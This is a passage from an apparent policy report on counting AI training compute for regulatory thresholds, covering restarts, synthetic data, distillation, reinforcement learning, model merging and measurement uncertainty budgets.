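The total becomes harder to defend if the developer reuses part of the lost stretch. Developers often average several checkpoints to produce the final model, as Meta did for Llama 3. If one of those checkpoints comes from the lost stretch, that stretch counts under both the Commission's rule on combined models and Erben and colleagues' rule on merging. The averaging takes almost no computation but would raise the declared total by up to 20%.

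The relative gap between the two totals is the number of rewound tokens divided by the number on the final path. It was apparently zero for Llama 3.1 405B. Training OPT-175B took at most 2.3 times the necessary operations, the figure if the chips had spent all of the lost 56% of the time on training that was later discarded. The true figure was certainly lower, because the engineers paused the run for diagnostic tests during manual restarts. A developer that restarted from scratch just before the end would perform about twice the operations on the final path.

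If counters show 20% more computation than the developer declared, the developer may have rewound the run or concealed 300 billion tokens. A reviewer can't tell which from the counters alone and would need the checkpoint log, with the time and step number at which each restart began.

### Abandoned branches and experiments

The Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the final training run. They regard experiments as contributing to the field's general progress, like the published research that every developer draws on. The Commission's exemption is narrower, because it applies only if the sole benefit was what people learned. It would cover the small models that Meta trained, with up to 10^22 FLOP, to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

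Meta's "code expert" is harder to classify. Meta branched off from the main pre-training run and trained the branch on another trillion tokens, mostly code. It then used the branch to help collect human annotations and to generate training examples for the final model. If the branch was the full 405-billion-parameter model, the extra training took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 6% of the main run. The Forum would probably leave this compute out, as would Erben and colleagues, because the branch's parameters never became part of the released model. The Commission's exemption for research doesn't fit, because the branch supplied training data as well as lessons for researchers. A provider might still rely on a separate exemption for models whose outputs train another model. Casper and colleagues would count the compute. For a main run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a branch of the same relative size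 would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues warn that developers could exploit such exclusions. A developer could use 60% of its allowance to reach a checkpoint, then train four different continuations, each with the remaining 40%, and keep the best. The declared path would use 100% of the allowance, but the chips would have performed 220%. The Forum's argument is weak here, because choosing the best of four continuations puts information from all four into the final model. None of the rule-makers has estimated how much this improves a model.

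A treaty body should not count every experiment, but it could count continuations that were alternatives to the released version, which it could identify from a scheduler log. It could leave out stretches that the developer abandoned because training had failed. It should also require a separate total for each branch, because an abandoned branch is still a trained model that anyone with a copy of its checkpoint can use.

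### A line for the budget

For each restart, the developer should use the log to calculate the length of the lost work, subtracting the checkpoint's step number from the step number at which the run stopped. The result is almost exact, so the repeated steps add very little to the uncertainty.

Without such a log, a developer can estimate the repeated work by multiplying the number of interruptions by half the checkpoint interval. If a fault is equally likely at any point in the interval, the relative standard uncertainty of this estimate is 1 ÷ √(3n) for n interruptions, or about 3% for 419 interruptions and 15% for 15. Not knowing the interval matters more. For a run like Llama 3 with an interval somewhere between 4 and 30 minutes, the repeated work is between 1% and 8% of the running time. If every value in that range is equally likely, the estimate is 4.6%, with a standard uncertainty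 of 2 percentage points.

The number of interruptions should also come from records. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for Llama 3 on 16,000. That is one failure about every 8,000 chip-hours for the smaller job and every 43,000 for the larger, so the rate on one cluster does not reliably predict the rate on another.

For the rewound run of 100 billion parameters, assume 758,000 H100 chip-hours on 2,048 chips at 40% utilization, a fault every 50,000 chip-hours (the rate that Epoch AI derives from Llama 3) and a checkpoint every 30 minutes. The developer would expect about 15 faults and could declare:

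| Line | Amount | Standard uncertainty | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on the path to the finished model | 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 1–2% | always counted |
| Steps repeated after 15 faults | 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 15% without a log | counted only if the rule includes them |
| Stretch rewound after divergence | 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1–2% | counted only if the rule includes it |
| Idle time | 0 FLOP | none | removed from the chip-hours |

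The total is 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP without the two disputed lines and 1.09 × 10^24 with them, so the developer should declare both figures.

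## Generated data, distillation and fine-tuning

Steps repeated after a fault still train the model that the developer will declare. Developers also use compute to run finished models that write training text, guide the training of smaller models and grade answers. This work adjusts no parameters, so the formula of six operations per parameter leaves it out, and the rule-makers disagree about how to treat most of it.

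### What each stage costs

A model generates text with one forward pass per new token, reusing stored results for the tokens before it. Each pass takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, compared with 6N for training on a token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Processing each prompt token also takes about 2N, unless the server has stored the results from an earlier request with the same opening.

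Developers often keep only the best of what a model writes, which raises the cost of each token they use. If the generating model has G active parameters, the model in training has S, and the developer keeps a share k of the tokens, then the cost of generating the text, divided by the cost of training on it once, is

G ÷ (3 × S × k).

If the generator and the model being trained are the same size, generating the data takes a third as much compute as training when the developer keeps all the output, and 3.3 times as much when it keeps a tenth. If the generator is four times as large and the developer keeps a tenth, generation takes 13 times as much compute as training.

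In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. In the classic form, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Both models read the same text, but the teacher runs only a forward pass, so each token takes 2G + 6S operations. A teacher four times the student's size performs eight operations for every six of the student's. Distillation can save a lot of training compute. According to Epoch AI, an early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train BERT. A developer can also have the teacher write ordinary text and train the student on that, in which case the teacher's share is the compute used to generate the text.

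In reinforcement learning, the model first writes answers, which takes 2N operations per token. A grader then scores them. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs a piece of code, which needs hardly any work from AI chips, or a reward model, which is a separate model trained to judge answers. A reward model with R active parameters needs 2R operations per token. The developer then updates the main model on the graded answers, at 6N operations per token. If the reward model is as large as the main model, the total is 10N, and a developer that declares only the updates leaves out 40% of the work. If the developer also scores ten answers for each one it trains on, the total rises to 46N for each token it trains on, of which the updates account for only 6N.

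In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers, which again takes 6ND of compute, or less if the developer freezes part of the model. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation, a common version, the updates take 6N per token, and running a copy of the model from before this stage on the same answers takes another 2N.

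### How large the stages are

Erben and colleagues calculate the cost of preference tuning for Tülu 405B, a model from the US research institute AllenAI:

8 × 150 × 10^6 tokens × 405 × 10^9 parameters ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

The fine-tuning took about one eighty-thousandth of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model, and it raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. The figure excludes the work of writing and grading the answers, most of which other models did.

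| Stage | Model | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Preference tuning | Tülu 405B | 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 0.001% of pre-training |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI's o1 | probably under 10% of pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% |
| Writing training text | Microsoft's phi-4 | about 25% of pre-training |

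The estimates differ in quality. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues used the size of Meta's pre-training batches to guess how many examples it used in each step. This implies 144 million examples of 1,000 tokens each. If Meta used a tenth as many examples per step, the compute was also a tenth as large. Epoch AI concedes that Phi-4 is an extreme case, because an unusually large part of its training text came from another model, GPT-4o.

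The 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 can be read in two ways. Erben and colleagues mean a fifth of the whole compute budget, which is a quarter of the pre-training compute. Epoch AI gives a fifth of the pre-training compute for R1-Zero, a sister model. DeepSeek built both models on the pre-trained V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two readings give 8.2 × 10^23 and 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The difference is larger than the 10^23 FLOP that the strictest treaty draft allows for an entire post-training run.

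These estimates date from 2025, and the shares at the frontier are probably larger now. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and thought it could soon make up most of the training compute in frontier models. Starting from 10%, one tenfold increase would bring it level with pre-training. That growth rate can't have lasted long afterward, because even tenfold growth every five months would multiply the compute by about 60,000 in two years. A reviewer in 2026 therefore can't infer the current share from the trend and has to ask the developer. In 2025, Erben and colleagues knew of only one maker of reasoning models, DeepSeek, that had shared details of how it divided its compute.

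A training stage that uses little compute can still change a model a lot. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning took about 2% as much compute as the original training.

### Generated text

The European Commission wants providers to count the forward passes that generate a model's training text, unless the text is publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too. If a model writes 100 samples and the provider trains on the best 10, the forward passes for all 100 count, because the provider needed all of them to find the 10.

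Public generated text is exempt because nobody can reliably tell it from the rest of the internet. But the exemption applies no matter who published the text, so a developer could generate a trillion tokens, put them online and leave the compute out of its declaration. For half-finished models, Casper and colleagues suggest counting whatever the same developer released in the previous six months or so, and that rule would work for text as well.

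The Commission also exempts failed data-generation experiments whose results the provider discards, which is hard to reconcile with its rule on discarded samples. A developer that keeps the best tenth of one large batch has to count the compute for the whole batch, but one that generates ten smaller batches and discards nine could exclude those nine as failed experiments, even though both used the same amount of compute.

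Erben and colleagues would exclude from the declared total the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text, including the compute used to train the model that wrote it. They argue that the text keeps its value after the run and can train any number of other models, much like human-written text. They also want to treat companies that generate data in-house the same as companies that buy it. Finally, they say that developers discard such different shares of their samples that no consistent compute figure per sample exists. This last objection is weak if the developer ran the generator itself, because its servers can log every token, including those in discarded samples.

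The argument from reuse is better, but it works only while compute is used as a filter. Under a ban, a developer whose training run is already at the limit could still improve the model by generating a hundred times as much text and keeping the best 1%. If generation doesn't count, nothing limits how much compute the developer can use this way. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice is in tension with the AI Act's recital on what to count.

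### Teachers and graders

Training the teacher can take more compute than training the student. The Commission and Erben et al. exclude the teacher's training compute from the student's total, while Casper et al. include it. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which they say learned partly from R1, while its widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute spent on R1. The example also shows that their rule would be hard to apply, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's pre-trained parameters, and adding all of R1's compute to V3's total would count V3's pre-training twice.

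Erben and colleagues count the teacher's forward passes when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. They reason that such signals depend on the current state of the model being trained, so nobody could reuse them. That is nearly true of preference tuning, where the signals come from an earlier copy of the same model. But a separate teacher gives the same probabilities for a fixed text whatever the student has learned, and those probabilities could train a second student. By their own reasoning, Erben and colleagues should leave these passes out. The Commission doesn't mention the passes, but its general rule, to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, covers them.

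The rules agree more on reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues count the sampling and the grader's passes, as they do AlphaGo Zero's self-play, and the Commission's general rule gives the same result. Neither counts the training of a reward model, although Erben and colleagues make an exception when two models improve each other during training. Excluding reward model training may leave out something important, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited strong reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

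The end-to-end rule that Casper and colleagues attribute to the Frontier Model Forum excludes the compute used by the generator, the teacher and the reward model. Casper and colleagues count all three, along with data preparation, which can take a lot of compute. For example, a model with 5 billion parameters performs 10^23 operations if it reads 10 trillion tokens of web text to score their quality.

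### The 20% rule

Erben and colleagues propose an allowance that lets a developer certify that its minor stages together stay below 20% of total compute, instead of tracking each one. The allowance suits preference tuning on the scale of Tülu 405B, where detailed tracking would serve no purpose.

The rule works badly for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning could go untracked if it took a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or 17% of the total, but was just too large for the exemption if it took a fifth of the total. Yet Erben and colleagues cite this stage as their main evidence that training methods have changed. Like the Forum's 5% allowance, and for the same reason, the exemption also saves little work near a ban.

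### The treaty draft's separate limit

Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on each post-training run. They define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Post-training includes all training of models that existed before the agreement took effect. Developers would count either their operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations in training or sampling would count in full.

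The limit exists because of models that are already available. As of mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, but feasible to stop them from making large changes to them. The limit equals about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute. Preference tuning on the scale of Tülu 405B would use 1/200 of the limit, while reinforcement learning on the scale of R1 would use seven or eight times the limit.

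According to the draft treaty's notes, the post-training limit is meant for older models, but the article bans any post-training run above it. A new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^23 FLOP of reinforcement learning would therefore break the treaty despite being well below the threshold of the main ban.

In another respect the draft is too loose, because the limit applies to each run and the text doesn't say whether successive runs on one model add up. A developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each on the same model. Inspectors would at least know about these, since every run above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval. They would not know about runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP, twelve of which together exceed the limit for a single run.

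Generating text for a later training run doesn't optimize any parameters, so the draft apparently doesn't count it. Existing frontier models could then generate training data for new ones without using up anyone's allowance. The main safeguard is a list of approved techniques, which is binding for every run above 10^22 FLOP. The treaty body could leave distillation off that list.

### One model under every rule

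Suppose a company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters. It generates a trillion tokens with its own unreleased teacher model, which has 100 billion active parameters, and keeps the best 100 billion tokens for pre-training. After pre-training, it uses distillation, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a reward model of 25 billion parameters.

| Work | Tokens | Operations per token | FLOP |
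|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2.4 trillion | 6 × 50 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Writing the training text | 1 trillion | 2 × 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Distillation, student's updates | 100 billion | 6 × 50 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| Distillation, teacher's passes | 100 billion | 2 × 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10 billion | 6 × 50 billion | 3 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, sampling | 200 billion | 2 × 50 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 |
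| Reinforcement learning, grading | 200 billion | 2 × 25 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, updates | 200 billion | 6 × 50 billion | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Training the reward model | 20 billion | 6 × 25 billion | 3 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher | 1.5 trillion | 6 × 100 billion | 9.0 × 10^23 |

The rules give these totals:

| Rule | What it counts here | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, using the 20% rule | pre-training only | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
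| Frontier Model Forum | all updates to the final model | 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Erben and colleagues, tracking everything | the updates, sampling, grading and the teacher's passes | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| European Commission | the same, and writing the text | 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Casper and colleagues | everything | 1.97 × 10^24 FLOP |

The largest total is 2.7 times the smallest, though every row uses the same token counts and model sizes. The Commission's total exceeds 10^24 only because it includes the 900 billion tokens that the company threw away, which took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. If the company published the generated text before training, the Commission's rule would give 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

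Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the pre-training is legal, but whether the post-training is legal depends on how the treaty body counts it. Distillation (5.0 × 10^22), fine-tuning (3 × 10^21) and reinforcement learning (9.0 × 10^22) are each below the post-training limit. Together they total 1.43 × 10^23, which exceeds it. If the treaty body counts only the updates, the total is 9.3 × 10^22, which is within the limit.

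### Merged models

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. For a merged model, Erben and colleagues would count the compute of any shared base model once and add the compute used separately for each version. If two teams each use 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP to specialise the same 6 × 10^23 FLOP base model and then merge the results, the total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, although each version alone used only 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also includes the compute used to train the weights that go into a combined model.

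Erben and colleagues treat a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models differently, counting only the compute of its largest component. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP under this rule, rather than their sum of 10^26. They defend the rule as practical and admit that a developer could use it to hide compute, but they see no evidence that the practice will spread. A ban would give developers a motive, because they could combine ten models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and declare only 9 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues do not add up compute for systems that only pass each question to one of several separate models, because no parameters change.

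### Models that another company modifies

Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 otherwise. A company above the limit has to document only its own changes, but if the original was a systemic-risk model, the full systemic-risk duties apply to the modified model.

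The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It doesn't explain why it chose a third, and says that few modifications may currently reach that level. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used a fifth to a quarter as much compute as pre-training, so it would have stayed below the limit if another company had done it, despite the large gains in mathematics.

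Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B adds 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold. If A had done the extra training, it would have to notify the Commission, which treats everything a provider does to its own model as part of one lifecycle, even after release. But B did it, using less than a third of A's compute, so B doesn't count as a provider, and apparently neither company has to report the total.

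Under a ban, a model of 9 × 10^23 FLOP could pass the limit in this way as it moves from one company to the next. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer, which stops companies with an agreement from deliberately splitting the training. But they exempt open resources, so the gap remains when the base model is free to download. They mention one possible remedy, a second threshold for further work on models already above the first, which comes from a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

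A treaty body could instead count the base model's compute toward each new version. This would work for new models, because any run large enough to matter would already have been declared, but not for the older models above 10^24 FLOP, since even an hour of fine-tuning one of them would then be illegal.

### Why these lines are harder to measure

A developer that buys text from another company's model usually doesn't know how large the model is. If the model could have between 50 billion and 500 billion active parameters, generating a trillion tokens took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. UltraFeedback, a dataset that Erben and colleagues describe, drew on 17 models, many of them closed.

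The invoice can narrow the range. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from its market value, and Erben and colleagues cite about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP of training. At that rate, $100,000 pays for about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Unless the seller charges less than its costs, the true amount is probably lower, because the price includes the seller's margin and chips are usually less busy when they generate text than when they train.

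Compute for text that a developer generates itself is easier to account for, unless the same servers also answer customers. The chip records then don't distinguish the two kinds of work. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer would have to reserve hardware for the work that counts toward the threshold, which can slow communication between chips. Logging each job's tokens and multiplying the count by 2N avoids the problem.

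The 40% utilization typical of pre-training is also a poor guide for generation. For every new token, a chip reads all the active parameters from memory and performs two operations on each. An Nvidia H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, and a 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, so a server that handles one request at a time gets at most about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s from each chip, or 0.3% of the peak. A server that handles 64 requests in one batch reads the parameters once for the whole batch and can reach about 22%. Multiplying the chip-hours by 40% would therefore overstate the compute almost twofold for batches of 64 and more than a hundredfold for single requests.

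Pre-training is one long job with one log, but the later stages consist of many short jobs, often run by different teams. Someone has to decide whether each job's result went into the released model, and may not know until long after the job has finished. Current counting rules also don't clearly cover some of this compute. For example, according to Epoch AI, the makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese language model, used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and scoring guides.

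A developer with token logs from its own generator can defend a standard uncertainty of 2% or 3% for the compute used to generate text. Most of that uncertainty comes from how it counts prompts and attention. If it saved only the tokens it kept, it has to guess the share it threw away. If it remembers keeping between 10% and 50%, its highest estimate of the compute is five times its lowest.

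## Combining the components into an interval

A reviewer needs one interval for the total, even though a developer may know its token count to within 1% and still have to guess how much generated text it threw away. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which laboratories follow for their uncertainty budgets, explains how to calculate that interval. The current text is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a joint body of the international organisations for measurement and standards.

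### The rules for combining

The method works only on standard uncertainties, so the developer has to convert other measures of uncertainty first. The developer divides the half-width of a supplier's 95% interval by 1.96, and the half-width of a range with equally likely values by √3. JCGM warns against entering the largest conceivable error instead, because the combined result would have no clear meaning.

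Within one stage of training, the developer multiplies chip-hours, peak throughput and utilization. The relative uncertainties then combine through their squares:

(u_C ÷ C)² = (u_M ÷ M)² + (u_H ÷ H)² + (u_U ÷ U)²

C is the compute of the stage, M is the number of chip-hours, H is the peak throughput, and U is the utilization. Each u is the standard uncertainty of the quantity in its subscript, and its square is the variance.

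Stages add up to a total, and there the developer combines the absolute variances, in FLOP:

u_T² = u_1² + u_2² + u_3²

The two formulas differ because a 10% error in utilization changes the product by 10%, while an error of 10^23 FLOP in one stage changes the total by 10^23 FLOP, regardless of the size of the other factors or stages. JCGM gives a shortcut for calculations that are neither plain products nor plain sums, such as an attention count over texts of many lengths. The developer recalculates the total with one input raised by its standard uncertainty, then with it lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two totals is that input's contribution to the uncertainty.

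Both formulas assume that the errors are independent. In JCGM's counterexample, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against a single standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard shifts all ten values in the same direction, so the total resistance is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohms.

A developer that uses one utilization figure for every stage has the same problem, so the errors from that figure add directly:

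u_T = u_1 + u_2 + u_3

When two errors partly share a cause, the formula for their combined uncertainty is u_T² = u_1² + u_2² + 2 × r × u_1 × u_2, where r is the correlation, a number between −1 and +1. The correlation is negative if, for example, the staff know the total chip-hours but not how they divide between pre-training and fine-tuning. Any hours missing from one line are then counted in the other, and the errors cancel in the total as long as both stages ran at the same utilization.

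The easiest way to handle a shared figure is to make it an input of its own:

T = U × (M_1 × H_1 + M_2 × H_2 + M_3 × H_3)

Utilization now appears once, and its error applies once to the whole sum. A reviewer should insist on this. Otherwise, a developer could list each day of a 36-day run as a separate line, all with the same assumed utilization, and treat the 36 errors as independent. That would cut the uncertainty from utilization to a sixth of its value, even though the developer had learned nothing new about its chips.

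The last step is to multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor of 2, which gives an interval with about 95% confidence. A factor of 3 gives about 99%. JCGM considers this adequate when the combined errors roughly follow a bell curve and there is enough evidence behind the uncertainty estimate. It also asks that the factor always be stated, so that readers can divide by it to recover the standard uncertainty.

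### A worked declaration

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP, the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 10. A developer pre-trains a model on 8,000 chips for 36 days. The chips have a peak of 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and hardware counters show a utilization of 0.36:

8,000 × 36 × 86,400 s × 0.989 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.36 = 8.86 × 10^24 FLOP.

The staff put the standard uncertainty of the utilization at 0.03, which is 8.3% of its value. They put the chip-hours at 2% and the peak at 1%, because the chips' clock speed varied. For pre-training, that gives

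√(8.3² + 2² + 1²) = 8.6%, or 0.764 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer also generated training text with another model, at a cost of 0.6 ± 0.24, and did fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for 0.4 ± 0.10. (These ± figures are standard uncertainties.) The total is 9.86, and its standard uncertainty is

√(0.764² + 0.24² + 0.10²) = 0.81.

| Source of uncertainty | Standard uncertainty | Effect on the total (10^24 FLOP) | Share of the variance |
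|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training: utilization | 8.3% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Pre-training: chip-hours | 2% | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pre-training: peak throughput | 1% | 0.09 | 1% |
| Generated data | 40% | 0.24 | 9% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 25% | 0.10 | 2% |

The shares sum to 101% because of rounding. The developer would declare (9.9 ± 1.6) × 10^24 FLOP with a coverage factor of 2, an interval from about 8.3 × 10^24 to 11.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

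The best estimate is 0.14 below the limit, or 0.17 standard uncertainties. About 43% of a bell curve centered on the estimate lies above the limit, so there is about a 43% chance that the run broke the ban.

The three stages add up to the total, and their combined uncertainty is 8% of it. Combining their relative uncertainties (8.6%, 40% and 25%) as if the stages were multiplied together would give 48%. It is also a mistake to count one effect twice, for example by keeping the 1% for the peak when the utilization figure already reflects the slower clock.

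JCGM also tells laboratories to correct a known error, such as idle hours in the chip records, instead of widening the interval to cover it, because a wider interval would still have the wrong centre.

### Better measurement or a clearer rule

Utilization causes 84% of the variance, so better utilization data would reduce the total uncertainty most. Suppose the developer recovers its complete counter logs and can defend a standard uncertainty of 3% in utilization for all of pre-training. If the estimate stays at 8.86, the uncertainty of the total falls from 0.81 to 0.37, but the chance of being over the limit falls only from 43% to 35%.

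Now suppose the treaty body decides that generated data doesn't count.

| | Generated data counts | Generated data doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training known to 8.6% | 9.9 ± 0.81, 43% chance of being over | 9.3 ± 0.77, 17% chance |
| Pre-training known to 3% | 9.9 ± 0.37, 35% chance | 9.3 ± 0.28, under 1% chance |

With good records, the boundary rule determines whether the estimate exceeds the limit. The disputed compute for generated data is only 6% of the total, but it is four times the gap between the estimate and the limit. A developer in this position would gain more from a clear ruling on it than from months of work on its logs. With the poor records, though, the same ruling still leaves a 17% chance of a violation.

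The 35% understates what measurement can do, because it assumes that the better measurement would exactly match the old estimate, when it would probably differ. On the developer's present information, measuring pre-training compute to 3% has about a 30% chance of putting the whole 95% interval on one side of the limit (20% for compliance, 11% for a violation). In the other 70% of cases, the interval would still include the limit.

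### When to use logarithms or simulation

Doubling a standard uncertainty gives a symmetrical interval, which doesn't make sense for a very uncertain quantity that can't be negative. For example, Epoch AI's "Confident" label has a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty of roughly 67%. For an estimate of 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the doubled interval would start at about −0.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

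For a product, working with logarithms solves this problem, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. JCGM points out that this makes the calculation exact instead of approximate. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. Dividing this by 1.64, the multiplier for a 90% interval, gives a standard uncertainty of 0.67 on the logarithmic scale. Doubling that and converting back gives a factor of 3.8 either way, so the interval runs from 0.26 × 10^24 to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Logarithms are worth using once any factor is uncertain by more than about 20%. Below that, calculating with or without them gives nearly the same answer.

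Logarithms don't help with a sum of stages, because the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into separate terms. If one stage is large and its possible values are lopsided, the developer can use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for every input, according to how likely each value is, and calculates the total, repeating this perhaps 100,000 times. The middle 95% of the totals is the interval, and the share of totals above the limit is the estimated chance of a violation. Errors shared across stages, such as an error in utilization, are easy to include because the program picks one value per round and uses it for every stage.

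In the worked declaration, simulation would change the result very little. If utilization is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.31 and 0.41, instead of following a bell curve with the same standard uncertainty, the interval runs from 8.4 to 11.3 and the chance of being over the limit is about 45%.

Simulation requires the developer to choose a probability distribution for each input, and the choice can matter. Suppose the developer bought its generated data from another company's model of unknown size, and generating it took between 0.1 and 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If every value in that range is equally likely, the best estimate is 0.55 × 10^24 FLOP. If every doubling is equally likely, which is a more natural assumption when the model's size is unknown, the best estimate is 0.39 × 10^24 FLOP. The second assumption lowers the chance of exceeding the limit from 41% to 33%, which is as large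 a change as measuring pre-training compute to within 3% would make.

### One margin, or the sum of worst cases

The European Commission gives no rule for combining the uncertainties of the parts of a run. For the worked declaration, its 30% margin gives a range of 6.9 to 12.8, almost twice as wide as the interval from the budget. Erben and colleagues also want regulators to allow a margin of error, but don't suggest how large it should be. Their reason is that the software that drives the chips and translates the training program for them can change the count.

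An advantage of a single margin is that nobody can shrink it by entering an optimistic value in a table. But it doesn't show which input to improve, and a reviewer can't use it to calculate the chance of a violation unless it comes with a stated probability.

Adding up worst cases assumes that all the errors point the same way, which makes the interval too wide unless they share a cause. In the worked declaration, the true total is 12.6 if all five inputs are two standard uncertainties too low, and 7.3 if all five are two too high. According to the budget, the chance of a total above 12.6 is about 1 in 3,000. When the errors do share a cause, the formula for correlated errors already adds them.

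Older measurement practice favoured deliberately large, "safe" uncertainties, which JCGM rejects. Understating uncertainty makes people trust a result they shouldn't, but overstating it also does harm, as when a factory scraps good products. Under a ban, it could lead a treaty body to treat a legal run as suspect. JCGM allows an institution to multiply a realistic uncertainty by a safety factor afterwards, provided it states the factor. A treaty body that wants to be cautious should apply such a factor itself, because nobody can undo many small exaggerations spread through a developer's table.

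### Averaging the two counts

A developer that has both a hardware-based and an architecture-based count of the same work needs a way to get one figure from them. In the body of their study, Erben and colleagues use the geometric mean. In the annex, which gives developers their instructions, Erben and colleagues base the final figure on the harmonic mean, which for two counts a and b is

2 × a × b ÷ (a + b).

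They say this makes the measurement more robust. Whenever the counts differ, though, the harmonic mean is lower than the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average. Suppose the counts are 7 and 14 × 10^24 FLOP, a factor of 2 apart, which Erben and colleagues consider possible for honest estimates. The ordinary average is 10.5, the geometric mean 9.9 and the harmonic mean 9.3. If the legal limit is 10, the run exceeds it by the ordinary average but not by the other two.

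The harmonic mean is biased low because it gives more weight to the smaller count, in this case two-thirds, whichever count is more accurate. It is always less than twice the smaller count, however large the other one is. A developer whose chips performed 50 × 10^24 FLOP could understate its tokens, report an architecture-based count of 5.5 × 10^24, and get a harmonic mean of 9.9 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance, but this gap is a factor of 9, so it would not meet that test. The low bias matters little for a filter whose users think in factors of ten, but it is a serious flaw for a ban because it is largest when the two counts disagree most.

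Weighting each count by its precision is better. Each count gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance:

(a ÷ u_a² + b ÷ u_b²) ÷ (1 ÷ u_a² + 1 ÷ u_b²)

The standard uncertainty of the weighted mean is 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ u_a² + 1 ÷ u_b²), which is always smaller than that of either count. Suppose the developer in the worked declaration has two counts for pre-training: a hardware-based count of 8.86 with a standard uncertainty of 8.6%, and an architecture-based count of 9.3 with a standard uncertainty of 3%. The harmonic mean, 9.07, is about halfway between them. The weighted mean is 9.25 ± 0.26, because the architecture-based count gets 88% of the weight. Adding the other stages brings the total to 10.25, and the chance of being over the limit rises from 43% to about 75%. If the architecture-based count had been 8.4, the chance would have fallen to about 6%.

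The weights are correct only if the two counts are independent, which requires a utilization figure that wasn't derived from the model's arithmetic. If the counts differ by more than about 2 × √(u_a² + u_b²), at least one has an error that its uncertainty doesn't cover, and averaging them won't correct it. For example, counts of 7 and 14 with uncertainties of a few percent need an investigation.

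### One total for each boundary rule

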